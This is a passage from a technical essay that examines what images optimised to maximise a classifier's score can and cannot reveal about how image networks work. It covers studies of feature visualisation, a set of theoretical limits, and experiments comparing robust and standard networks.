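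Neuhaus and colleagues made a fuller check for hummingbirds. They started from a plain grey image and optimised it toward one component of the "hummingbird" score. The result showed a bird feeder and no bird. They then found a feeder in 15% of the training photographs and part of one in another 15%. Finally, they collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Two of these showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

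They selected those photographs because the classifiers got them wrong, so the photographs show that the mistake happens but not how often. This is still much stronger evidence than the optimised picture alone.

### Dumbbells with arms

Three Google engineers, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), had published a similar reading in *Inceptionism* six years before the shark pictures. They optimised noise toward named classes, with a constraint that kept neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in natural images. Their four pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network may have "never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

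A single training photograph of a dumbbell on a rack would refute the claim that every dumbbell photograph includes an arm. The weaker claim that arms are common in those photographs would be easy to check by counting, but Mordvintsev and colleagues report no count. Their constraint probably did not produce the arms, since it favours smooth images of any kind.

They also concluded that the network had failed to capture the essence of a dumbbell. That does not follow, even if arms are common in the training photographs, because an optimiser adds whatever raises the score. If a dumbbell adds 10 points and an arm adds 1, the picture may well contain both, yet the network could still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor with no arm in view.

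"Dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes in Neuhaus and colleagues' collection of misleading photographs. Classifiers can therefore predict the class from some feature that accompanies dumbbells, even when no dumbbell is present. This makes Google's reading more plausible but does not establish that the feature is an arm.

### Drawings from a few strokes

White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, restricted the optimiser much more tightly, letting it change only the placement, thickness and colour of ink strokes. It searched at random for drawings that scored well on several networks at once. White then printed the drawings, photographed the prints and ran the photographs through classifiers. The scores are therefore for images that people can see, which avoids the clipping problem in MIT's tutorial.

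One print, made with an ensemble of six networks, is a simple drawing of a tick. It scored very highly for "tick" on those six and on seven others. On one network that had no part in making it, the print scored higher than all 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set, so a high score is a poor measure of resemblance.

The other seven networks also recognised the drawing, so it probably doesn't just exploit a peculiarity of the original six. But all 13 learned from ImageNet, so a bias in its photographs could affect them all. Adversarial examples also often transfer between networks, and White took the idea of using an ensemble from research on that effect. Networks may therefore agree on an image without responding to anything a person would recognise.

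White reduced the first of these problems with a drawing based on a separate collection of photographs of human eyes. Google's commercial image-recognition service gave it labels including "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". The service's training data are not public, so some overlap is possible, but a quirk of ImageNet is unlikely to explain the labels. The same kind of test would help with the shark pictures. If a model trained on other photographs also gave the barred picture a high "white shark" score, the bars would be less likely to reflect something specific to ImageNet.

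White also showed four pairs of drawings to 12 students who did not know the research. For each pair they chose among "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" and "starfish", and every student got all four right. A student guessing at random would do that about once in 256 attempts, so luck cannot explain the result. The task was easy, however, because the four options have very different outlines and the students only had to pick the best match rather than name the drawings unaided.

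### Jerseys with the rugby ball

Jain and Stergiou (2025), in *MIMIC*, extended the approach to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and produce text. They started from noise and asked the model what the image showed, offering the target and one wrong answer as options. The optimiser then changed the pixels to make the target word more likely.

The objective also included terms that penalised noise and abrupt changes between pixels. Another term pulled the mean and variance of the activations in the model's image encoder toward values measured on real photographs of the target.

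Optimising toward "rugby ball" produced sports jerseys and shorts, and optimising toward "barn" produced prairie. Jain and Stergiou read these as correlations that the models had learned. The clothing and prairie might instead come from the photographs used to compute the activation statistics. If many photographs of rugby balls include players, matching their statistics could put jerseys in the image even if jerseys had no effect on the model's answer. Repeating the experiment with statistics from photographs of rugby balls on their own would help separate the two explanations.

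They measured the effect of the additional terms with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones. For a model built on LLaMA3-8B, the distance was 422 when they optimised only for the target word, 317 when they added the activation term, and 178 with all the terms. The most realistic images are therefore also the ones most influenced by factors outside the model's answer.

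Jain and Stergiou also compared the model's answers with the targets and found close agreement. This supports the score claim, but their standard prompt already contains the target word, which weakens the evidence.

### Optimised images inside larger methods

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, December 2025) presents TEXTER, a system that explains individual predictions in words. TEXTER finds the six internal units that contributed most to a prediction and optimises an image to activate them. It then uses CLIP to find the closest matches among about 130 short descriptions generated by language models. For one photograph of a cat, an earlier method returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

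Yamauchi and colleagues optimised images to explain the labels that classifiers gave to photographs, then checked whether the classifiers gave the images the same labels. Across 1,000 photographs, a ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, a failure that readers could not have known about without this check. They then added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activations so that only a few are active at once. Optimising toward its features instead of the original units raised the transformer's match rate to 99%.

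Yamauchi and colleagues also tested whether TEXTER's descriptions matched the evidence that the classifier used. They located the region of the photograph that matched each description, then measured how the class score changed as they added that region to a blank image (the insertion test) or removed it from the photograph. For the ResNet-50, TEXTER's descriptions scored 0.490 on the insertion test, and descriptions picked at random from the same list scored 0.482. TEXTER beat random choice on all five models, by at most 0.042. The gap may be small partly because the random descriptions also came from a list of plausible features. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible description may not match the evidence behind a decision.

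*SALVE* also uses a sparse autoencoder, applied to a ResNet-18 with ten classes. When it optimises noise toward one of the autoencoder's features, round shapes appear first, then objects with the texture of a golf ball. *SALVE* then tests features by editing the network's weights. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes. Suppressing a "tower" feature hardly affected churches but lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped.

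These edits are good evidence that the network uses the features, but they do not test whether the features depend on what the optimised images seem to show. *SALVE* selects the main feature for each class because it responds strongly to photographs of that class. Suppressing it would probably make the network worse at recognising the class, whatever the optimised image looked like. To find out whether the golf-ball feature depends on dimples, someone would have to test it on smooth white balls.

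### What selection by eye hides

A single concept image can show that such an image exists and, if someone has scored the displayed version, that the model responds strongly to it. It can also suggest a new hypothesis. Boreiko and colleagues kept seeing text-like marks when they optimised toward "granny smith", although almost none of the training photographs were pictures of text. This led them to suspect watermarks, whose effect they then measured. The optimised images alone could not have settled the question.

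Published examples are much less informative about how often a feature appears. If bars appear in one run out of ten, someone who makes 20 pictures has an 88% chance of seeing them at least once, and publishing that picture would make bars look typical. Small samples are a problem even without selection. If three unselected pictures all contain bars, the true rate could still be as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level.

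Choosing among classes has a similar effect. If an optimiser produced a misleading but recognisable object for only 1% of classes, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would still supply ten striking examples. White rejected prints he did not find aesthetically pleasing, so the published drawings cannot show how often his system produces something recognisable.

The class name can also influence what people see. Vertical bars may look like a dive cage to someone who knows that the picture represents a white shark, but like a fence to someone who does not. A more informative demonstration would fix the classes and the number of noise images in advance and publish every picture with its score. People who do not know the class would describe what they see before anyone proposes an explanation.

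## What can be inferred from an image that maximises a score

Suppose a researcher publishes every "white shark" picture with its score, and people who do not know the class see bars in all of them. That would remove the doubts about selection. It would still not follow that the network uses cages when it classifies photographs, because that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The picture has a very high "white shark" score.
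2. The bars contribute to that score.
3. The network responds to bars in photographs as it does to bars in the picture.
4. Bars vary enough between photographs to affect how the network classifies them.

Scoring the displayed picture tests premise 1, painting out the bars tests premise 2, and counting cages in photographs tests premise 4. No measurement on the picture alone can establish premise 3, the transfer premise.

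### Same behaviour with different pictures, and the reverse

A toy example shows why. Let two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each image, a for the strength of the fin and b for the amount of bars, and suppose that b never exceeds 0.5 in a real photograph. Four models compute the shark score:

A = 10a − b

B = 10a − b + 20 · max(0, b − 0.5)

C = 9a + b

D = a + 9b

| Image | a | b | A | B | C | D |
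|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a shark, no cage | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Photograph of a shark behind a cage | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Photograph of a cage, no shark | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Artificial image, fin and solid bars | 1 | 1 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 10 |

A and B give the same score to every possible photograph, because B's extra term is zero until b passes 0.5. But A's highest-scoring image is a fin without bars, and B's is a fin behind solid bars. In photographs, more bars slightly lower B's score, so it would be wrong to conclude from B's image that bars help B recognise sharks. A feature's presence in a highest-scoring image therefore does not guarantee anything about how it affects scores on photographs, and different images from two networks do not show that the networks classify photographs differently.

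C and D have the same highest-scoring image, the same lowest-scoring image (a = 0, b = 0) and the same scores at both. The transfer premise is true here, and a viewer would correctly infer that bars raise the score. But the highest-scoring image cannot show how much the bars matter. C depends mainly on the fin, while D scores a cage without a shark higher than a shark without a cage.

Real networks can come close to both cases. B's behaviour is possible because its best image lies outside the range of photographs, as optimised images often do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image, optimised on a model that predicts brain activity, that raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area to about four times that for a portrait photograph. The paper adds that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any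 everyday sense. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately built networks like B, whose optimised images they could change while leaving the response to photographs almost intact.

In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues produced something closer to C and D. They retrained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to change which photographs most strongly activated the hidden units in one layer. Its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The top photographs changed drastically, but the optimised images hardly changed. One unit's optimised image still suggested cats, although most of its top photographs now showed goldfish. The units still ranked photographs in a fairly similar order overall, so the change was less complete than the difference between C and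 D.

### What Geirhos and colleagues proved

In a paper first released in 2023, Geirhos and colleagues asked when an image that maximises a function guarantees anything about the function's values on other images. Their functions take an image and return a number between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. They assume that the viewer has the exact images with the highest and lowest values, along with both values, which is more than concept probing supplies. A decoder is any rule that a person or program follows to turn these four items into predictions for all other images.

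Depending on the standard of prediction, the decoder might have to give the exact value, come within a chosen error, or only indicate whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the range, so a useful decoder has to do better than that.

| What the viewer knows about the function | What the four items guarantee |
|---|---|
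| Nothing | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It consists of straight pieces | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It only rises or only falls | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (curves only upward) | The worst error can still be a quarter of the range |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | Some information, if the rate is low enough |
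| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No reliable prediction in general |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Every value exactly |

The proof for increasing functions needs only two functions of one input x, where x ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the viewer learns that the minimum is 0, at x = 0, and the maximum is 1, at x = 1.

1. Let f₁ stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise in a straight line to 1.
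2. Let f₂ rise in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stay there.
3. Both fit everything the viewer has learned, so any decoder must make the same prediction for both.
4. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. If the decoder predicts p, its errors are p and 1 − p, and one of them is at least 0.5.

Each function has flat stretches, so it reaches its minimum or maximum at more than one point. Tilting these stretches slightly removes the ties and barely changes the error. The same argument applies to neural networks, which can reproduce both functions exactly because the functions consist of straight pieces.

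The result for weighted sums is somewhat stronger than Geirhos and colleagues state. In their proof for two inputs, they treat the function as fully recoverable when its lowest value is at (0, 0). C and D, divided by 10 to fit the 0-to-1 scale, are a counterexample because they agree on all four items but are different functions.

### What the theorems leave open

These worst-case results show that every function in a class has a possible twin that would mislead the decoder, but they do not show whether a given network is such a twin or how common twins are. The error is also measured as the maximum over all inputs, including noise. In the proof, this maximum occurs at an equal blend of the minimising and maximising images, which is rarely a natural photograph.

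Geirhos and colleagues' result for trained networks shows that some training set would produce the misleading function f₁, but not that ImageNet would. To obtain a network that computes f₁, they choose training inputs spread evenly over all possible images and assign labels with probabilities that match f₁.

A limit on how fast the function changes can let the viewer infer some values again. In the example above, a function that rises from 0 to 1 must have an average slope of 1. If its slope cannot exceed 1, it must be a straight line, and the viewer can predict every value. If the limit is 1.2, the value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the limit is 2, f₁ and f₂ are both possible again and that information is lost.

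Robust models tend to respond less to small perturbations, at least near their training photographs. Using a robust model for concept probing therefore makes the transfer premise more plausible but does not guarantee it.

A budget can also help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that penalising the size of the input could make the maximising image of a weighted sum reveal its weights. In the earlier linear example, a small ℓ2 budget starting from a = b = 0 would give C mostly fin and D mostly bars, in proportion to their weights. But for a deep network, those weights would hold only near the starting noise.

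Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory, that people should find units easier to interpret when the units behave more like linear functions. They studied 84 units in Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2014, and call their evidence preliminary. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first optimisation steps tended to have higher interpretability scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of that change and the score). How far the optimisation strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with the score (0.02).

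### Comparing paths through a network

The transfer premise would be more credible if optimised images and photographs of the same class activated similar units throughout the network. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in an unaltered Inception-V1. For each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, they made ten optimised images with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues and compared them with validation photographs that the network had classified correctly.

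For each pair of images, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations the two images produced in a layer. This correlation is 1 if both images rank the layer's units in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They repeated this for 138 layers and sub-layers, then rescaled the results so that 1 was the average similarity between two photographs from the same class and 0 was the average between two photographs from different classes.

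In roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the optimised images had similarity scores close to 0, meaning that an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose in the last third, as expected for images optimised to score highly in the final layer. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

An ordinary change of dataset does not explain why the optimised images scored low. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other photograph collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each collection were still much more similar to one another than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs. However, optimised images may differ from photographs far more than these collections differ from ImageNet, so looking unlike ImageNet photographs could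 still explain their low scores.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation, their term for activation maximisation, does not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurement supports a narrower conclusion because it compares whole layers. Two images could activate the same units that respond to a cage and still have a low correlation because everything else differs. A low correlation is therefore stronger evidence against the concept claim, which concerns the class as a whole, than against a use claim about one feature. A sparse concept image may also keep much of its starting noise, which would probably lower its similarity to natural images even if a fin in it activated the same units as a real fin. Geirhos and colleagues did not run this comparison on robust models or sparse images.

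High similarity would not establish what a unit detects either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would have high similarity, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

Later work has tried to make optimised images more natural by changing the optimiser. *VITAL* (2025) matches the activations of the optimised image to those of real photographs across several layers and gives more weight to activations relevant to the target. But because the objective now includes similarity to photographs, a high similarity score is no longer independent evidence for the transfer premise.

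### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The best reply to the theorems is that training on photographs does not produce functions at random. B needs a term that has no effect on any photograph, and nothing in training specifically favours learning such a term, though little in training would remove it either. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but they leave open how often it does.

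They also argue that a viewer who predicts one function well must predict its twin badly. That is true across the whole class of functions, but it matters little if training rarely produces the twin. Viewers predict better than chance in some experiments, which is compatible with the theorems.

Using an optimised image to infer how a network treats photographs relies on an empirical generalisation, that networks trained on photographs usually respond to a feature in photographs as they do in an optimised image. To support it, researchers would need to generate many concept images, name a feature in each in advance, and test whether adding or removing that feature in real photographs changes the class score. The share of successes would indicate how far to trust a new concept image. The watermark on Granny Smith apples is one success, but one striking published case cannot establish how often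 such tests succeed.

Evidence from hidden units suggests that an image that maximises a score may show only some of the features that raise it. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on its classification of ImageNet photographs. The 0.2% of photographs that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones, so an image optimised for it could easily show only snow.

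Class scores may be more consistent, because training ties each one to a single label. But a score well below the maximum can still affect which label an image gets. For example, whether a photograph of a tiger shark gets the right label depends partly on its "white shark" score.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a theoretical reason why a maximum can be unrepresentative. Maximising a score s(x) minus a penalty λR(x) gives the most probable image under the distribution

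π(x) ∝ exp(s(x) − λR(x)).

The penalty acts as an assumption about which images are likely. But in high dimensions, the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For instance, if each of an image's 150,528 values is independent normal noise around mid-grey, the most probable image is uniformly grey, yet practically every sample is speckled. The chance of drawing an image with less than half the usual amount of noise is below e⁻²¹¹⁶⁸. This example does not prove that every concept image is equally atypical.

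Zhou and colleagues propose drawing several samples from a distribution that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. They implement this with an image generator and test it on features inside DINOv3, a vision model from 2025. Samples close to natural photographs are more relevant to the transfer premise than a single extreme image, but the generator is itself a strong image prior. Favouring natural images may also hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

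Photographs provide more direct evidence, and Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a guarantee for it. They consider a finite list of candidate concepts and photographs drawn independently from the population of interest. For n photographs and K candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy with which each concept matches a unit's response is within

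√(log(2K/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. An optimised image does not count toward n, because it is not a draw from that population.

Yan and colleagues give a similar bound for the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a photograph with the concept than to one without it. Rare concepts require many more photographs. If a cage appears in 1% of the photographs, the margin in the same example grows to 23 points, and reducing it to 2.3 would take about a million photographs. These bounds are conservative, so fewer may be enough in practice.

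Even if the transfer premise is uncertain, a concept image can suggest which feature to test. Testing one feature named in advance instead of 1,000 candidates reduces the number of photographs the bound requires by about two-thirds. A strong match would still only be a correlation. If cages usually appear in clear blue water, the network may be responding to the water, and checking this requires photographs that differ only in whether a cage is present.

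## Same optimiser, different models

A concept image depends on both the optimiser and the network, so the simplest way to see what the network contributes is to change only the network. MIT's tutorial compares a standard and a robust ResNet-50, using the same noise image and settings for both and optimising toward "black widow", "jay" and "burrito". MIT describes the robust model's pictures as "much more pronounced" and closer to what a person would recognise as the class.

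The optimiser favours sparse marks in both runs, so if that alone could produce a jay, the standard network would have given an equally clear one. Frank-Wolfe also uses only the gradient's direction, not its length, so a network with steeper gradients does not get larger steps.

The comparison still leaves a lot open. It covers three classes, one noise image and one pair of networks, and the people who judged the pictures knew the classes. The tutorial gives no class scores, so the clearer pictures may have scored higher or lower than the noisy ones. Adversarial training also changes every weight in the network, and the two networks don't classify equally well. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, measured a similar pair on ImageNet:

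| ResNet-50 | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of radius 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |

So the clearer pictures probably come from the worse classifier.

### What adversarial training does to the gradient

A linear model shows why training on attacks changes the picture. Let the label y be +1 for a jay and −1 for any other bird, and let the score be w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model is right. An attacker who may change the image by an ℓ2 distance of r does the most damage by moving directly against the weights, and the margin falls to

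y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖₂.

Adversarial training therefore charges the model r times the length of its weight vector, which is also its input gradient.

Suppose an image has only two values. The first, a blue wing, is +0.5 or −0.5 and matches the label in 90% of photographs. The second, a faint texture, is +0.01 or −0.01 and always matches the label. The attack radius is 0.05.

| Weights (wing, texture) | Usual margin | Margin under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
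|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| (0, 100) | 1 | −4 | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 100) | 1.5 | −3.5 | 100% | 0% |

Standard training rewards a model for using the texture, because the texture always indicates the correct class. An adversarially trained model can't rely on it, because a feature used on its own survives the attack only if its size in photographs exceeds the attack radius. The robust model is therefore less accurate, and its gradient lies entirely along the wing feature.

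The model in the last row uses both features. On a photograph, the texture contributes twice as much to the model's margin as the wing, but its gradient is 100 times as large as the wing's. An optimiser that ranks values by gradient would pick the texture first, and the optimised image could easily leave out the wing even though the model uses it.

Robust models can still use textures that cover a large area. By the same arithmetic, an attack of radius 3 cannot cancel a pattern spread evenly over all 150,528 values if the pattern changes each value by more than about 0.008, or two of the 256 brightness levels. A deep network is only approximately linear near each image, but a small attack of radius r still lowers the score by roughly r times the length of the gradient.

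### Three experiments on readable gradients

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis built on *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), which used one robust ResNet-50 per dataset to generate, repair and alter images. To generate each ImageNet image, Santurkar and colleagues lowered the loss for the named class over 60 steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 40. They published randomly selected examples, which are better evidence of typical results than hand-picked ones.

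Santurkar and colleagues also rated their generated pictures on two automatic measures. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier gives the pictures confident and varied labels. Their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. They did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, scoring 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between networks and so get confident labels from other classifiers too. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the score weak evidence that the pictures look real.

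The starting images also helped. Santurkar and colleagues drew each one from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so it already had some of the class's typical colours and layout. A green background behind a bird could come from the starting image. MIT's tutorial starts from noise that contains nothing about the class, so the jay it made with a robust model is clearer evidence of what the model contributes, though it is only one image.

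Robust training doesn't guarantee sensible features either. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-robust network only to tell horses from zebras, it seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, which a network can solve from the background.

Engstrom and colleagues ran the same optimisation on standard and robust networks, adjusting images to activate single units in the layer just before the class scores. On the robust network, a given unit produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, including noise. The test photographs that most activated the unit also showed that feature. The standard network produced patterns that people could hardly make out. Adding random shifts and rotations to a standard VGG16, another image classifier, closed only part of the gap.

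In their most informative experiment, they altered one photograph until its activations in that layer were close to those of a second. The altered photograph came to look like the second on the robust network, but on the standard network it often still looked like itself. In those cases the optimiser had still nearly matched the activations, through changes that people don't see. On the robust network, it could not get close to the second photograph's activations without a change much larger than the perturbations used in training.

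Adversarial training is not the only way to get readable pictures. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + u), where u is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

Images optimised over 300 steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 40, resembled their target classes when the model was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs (noise level σ = 0.5) with no adversarial examples. An adversarially trained network gave similar results, while a standard network gave grainy versions of the starting image. With training noise of σ = 0.25, the pictures tended to contain scattered parts of the object, and with σ = 1 they tended to contain a single coherent object.

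This comparison changes the optimiser as well as the network. Each step on the smoothed network averages the gradients from 20 noisy copies, which could make the picture cleaner by itself. Kaur and colleagues partly address this by also using one noisy copy per step, and those pictures looked only slightly less developed. But they used a step size of 2.8 for the standard network and 0.7 for the others. They also do not report smoothing a network that had never trained on noise, a test that would show how much of the improvement comes from averaging alone.

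Training a classifier directly to have readable gradients also seems to make it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) did this in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* and found that the classifiers became considerably more resistant to attack. Croce and colleagues saw the same contrast between standard and robust versions of CLIP in 2025, so it is not limited to the ResNets of 2019.

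### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that covers all these training methods. They assume that realistic images, a tiny part of all possible images, form a smooth surface called the data manifold. A small change to a photograph then has two components. One moves the photograph along the surface to another realistic image, such as the same bird with a slightly longer tail, and the other moves it off the surface, as adding speckle does.

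Their first theorem is that the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold equals the share of the network's response to faint random noise that comes from the noise's off-manifold part. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 away from it, both shares are 16/25, or 64%. The proof takes a few lines, because for very faint noise the average squared response is proportional to the gradient's squared length. The theorem mostly restates what a readable gradient is and doesn't explain why robust training produces one.

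Srinivas and colleagues offer an informal argument for this. Several robust training methods in effect penalise the squared length of the gradient, which splits into an along-surface part and an off-surface part. A classifier needs the along-surface part to tell classes apart, so shrinking it reduces accuracy. Training can remove the off-surface part first, because shrinking that part doesn't reduce accuracy on the training photographs.

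They tested this on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, with several robust training methods and ten random seeds. To estimate the manifold they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture, here from 3,072 values to 128 numbers, and then reconstructs it. Three regimes appeared as they increased the strength of robust training:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along it | Accuracy | Gradients |
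|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | High | High | Noisy |
| Intermediate | Low | Little changed | High | Most readable |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falls sharply | Less readable |

They measured readability by comparing each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more probable. They acknowledge that this is a proxy. The practical lesson for concept probing is that the most robust network available may not give the clearest pictures.

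In the linear example, robust training removes sensitivity to a faint texture that predicts the class, whereas in the manifold argument it removes sensitivity that was never useful. The CIFAR-10 experiment can't easily distinguish the two, because an autoencoder that keeps 128 numbers probably discards faint textures, and sensitivity to a useful texture would then count as off-manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the best possible classifier has gradients only on the parts of an image that carry information about the label. If cages accompany white sharks in a dataset, they carry such information, so even a perfect classifier for that dataset could have gradients on the bars of a cage. A readable picture may therefore show a shortcut, such as the cage, as clearly as it shows the shark's fin. The theory also concerns gradients at realistic images, whereas concept probing starts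 from noise.

### Do standard models have the same features?

The tutorial's pictures from robust and standard networks may differ because robust networks have learned features closer to the ones people use. Alternatively, standard networks may have those features too, but the optimiser can raise the score more easily by other means. In that case, a different procedure should produce readable pictures from a standard network without retraining it.

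Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, did this with a standard VGG-16. They searched for a single perturbation that would turn many different photographs into, say, "nail" in the network's eyes:

1. They took 256 random ImageNet photographs, none from the target class, plus one "seed" image.
2. At each step they computed the gradient toward the target class on the seed and on 31 of the photographs, and gave the seed half the weight.
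3. They updated the perturbation, kept its ℓ2 norm below 10, and continued until the average probability of the target class reached 0.8.
4. They then passed the perturbation through the network's convolutional layers, multiplied the regions that activated those layers most by five, and erased the rest.
5. They continued optimising and repeated the erasure every 50 steps, up to 300.

The perturbations showed shapes that people can associate with the target classes. Similar ones appeared for a standard ResNet-50 and two other networks.

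Jalwana and colleagues used at least two image priors, in the sense used so far, although they say they assumed none. The first is that the perturbation had to work on many photographs at once, which favours patterns that don't depend on the details of any one photograph. Averaging over 31 photographs shrinks the unrelated parts of their gradients by a factor of about 5.6 relative to the parts they share. The second is the erasure step, in which the researchers chose to concentrate the pattern in a few regions determined by the network by deleting everything else.

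The photographs also activate more normal combinations of units than noise does. The layout of a pattern may depend on them too, because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, and different seeds gave different patterns. But the photographs exclude the target class, so the shape of the nail has to come almost entirely from the network's weights, unless a few nails appear in photographs with other labels. This is good evidence that a standard network contains recognisable features of its classes.

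It is weaker evidence about how much the network relies on them. The whole perturbation changes the label, but the recognisable shape may account for only part of that effect, and Jalwana and colleagues do not test it separately. They also chose the published examples and ran no tests with human viewers. They concluded that their pictures "drastically" weaken the case that standard networks are misaligned with human perception. The longer version, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), omits the word "drastically".

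In that later paper, however, Akhtar and colleagues computed a single perturbation for a whole class, for example to make a network classify airships as school buses. It changed no pixel value by more than 15 of 255 brightness levels. Adding it made a standard ResNet-50 assign 79.6% of test photographs to the chosen class, averaged over ten pairs of classes. A faint overlay can therefore change how a network classifies a clearly visible airship, even if the network has learned good airship features.

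Changing only how the gradient is computed can produce readable image changes from standard networks. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative, and backpropagation passes no gradient through a unit in that state. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replaced this on-off switch with a gradual one during the backward pass, leaving the weights and predictions unchanged. Ten steps were enough to add ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, while ordinary gradients with the same settings gave mostly noise. The method worked on a ResNet-50, a VGG network and a vision transformer.

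Satkiewicz and colleagues also measured infidelity, the error an explanation makes in predicting how the score responds to changes in the image. Over 1,000 photographs on the ResNet-50, infidelity was 29.5 with ordinary gradients and 5.4 with the new method. The new method did worse on a check of whether explanations for different classes differ, with an average similarity of 0.212 against 0.002. They suggest this is because classes share visual features, which is reasonable, but part of each picture could also be generic structure that appears whatever the target.

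Their result supports the second reading in the same limited way as the nail does. The ostrich features must come largely from a standard network's weights. But a switched-off unit contributes nothing to the photograph's score, and the softened backward pass still lets it contribute to the picture. The picture may therefore show features the network could respond to rather than ones it is using. Their five main measures also don't include the finished picture's class score. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker got readable images from standard CLIP by encoding the image differently, again without retraining.

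Both readings seem partly right. Standard networks contain features that people recognise, but they also respond strongly to faint patterns that robust training suppresses. Nobody has shown that the recognisable features are the same in standard and robustly trained networks. A direct test would remove the wing stripes from photographs of jays and compare how far each network's "jay" score falls, relative to its normal variation.

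### Randomising the weights

When a standard network yields a recognisable picture, some of what it shows may come from the optimisation procedure rather than the network. One control is to run the same procedure on an untrained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that matter to a prediction. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer downward. If the map barely changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned.

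*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) used a VGG network with random weights to reproduce the textures of existing pictures well. The content came from those pictures, but the result shows that the architecture can support convincing images without training.

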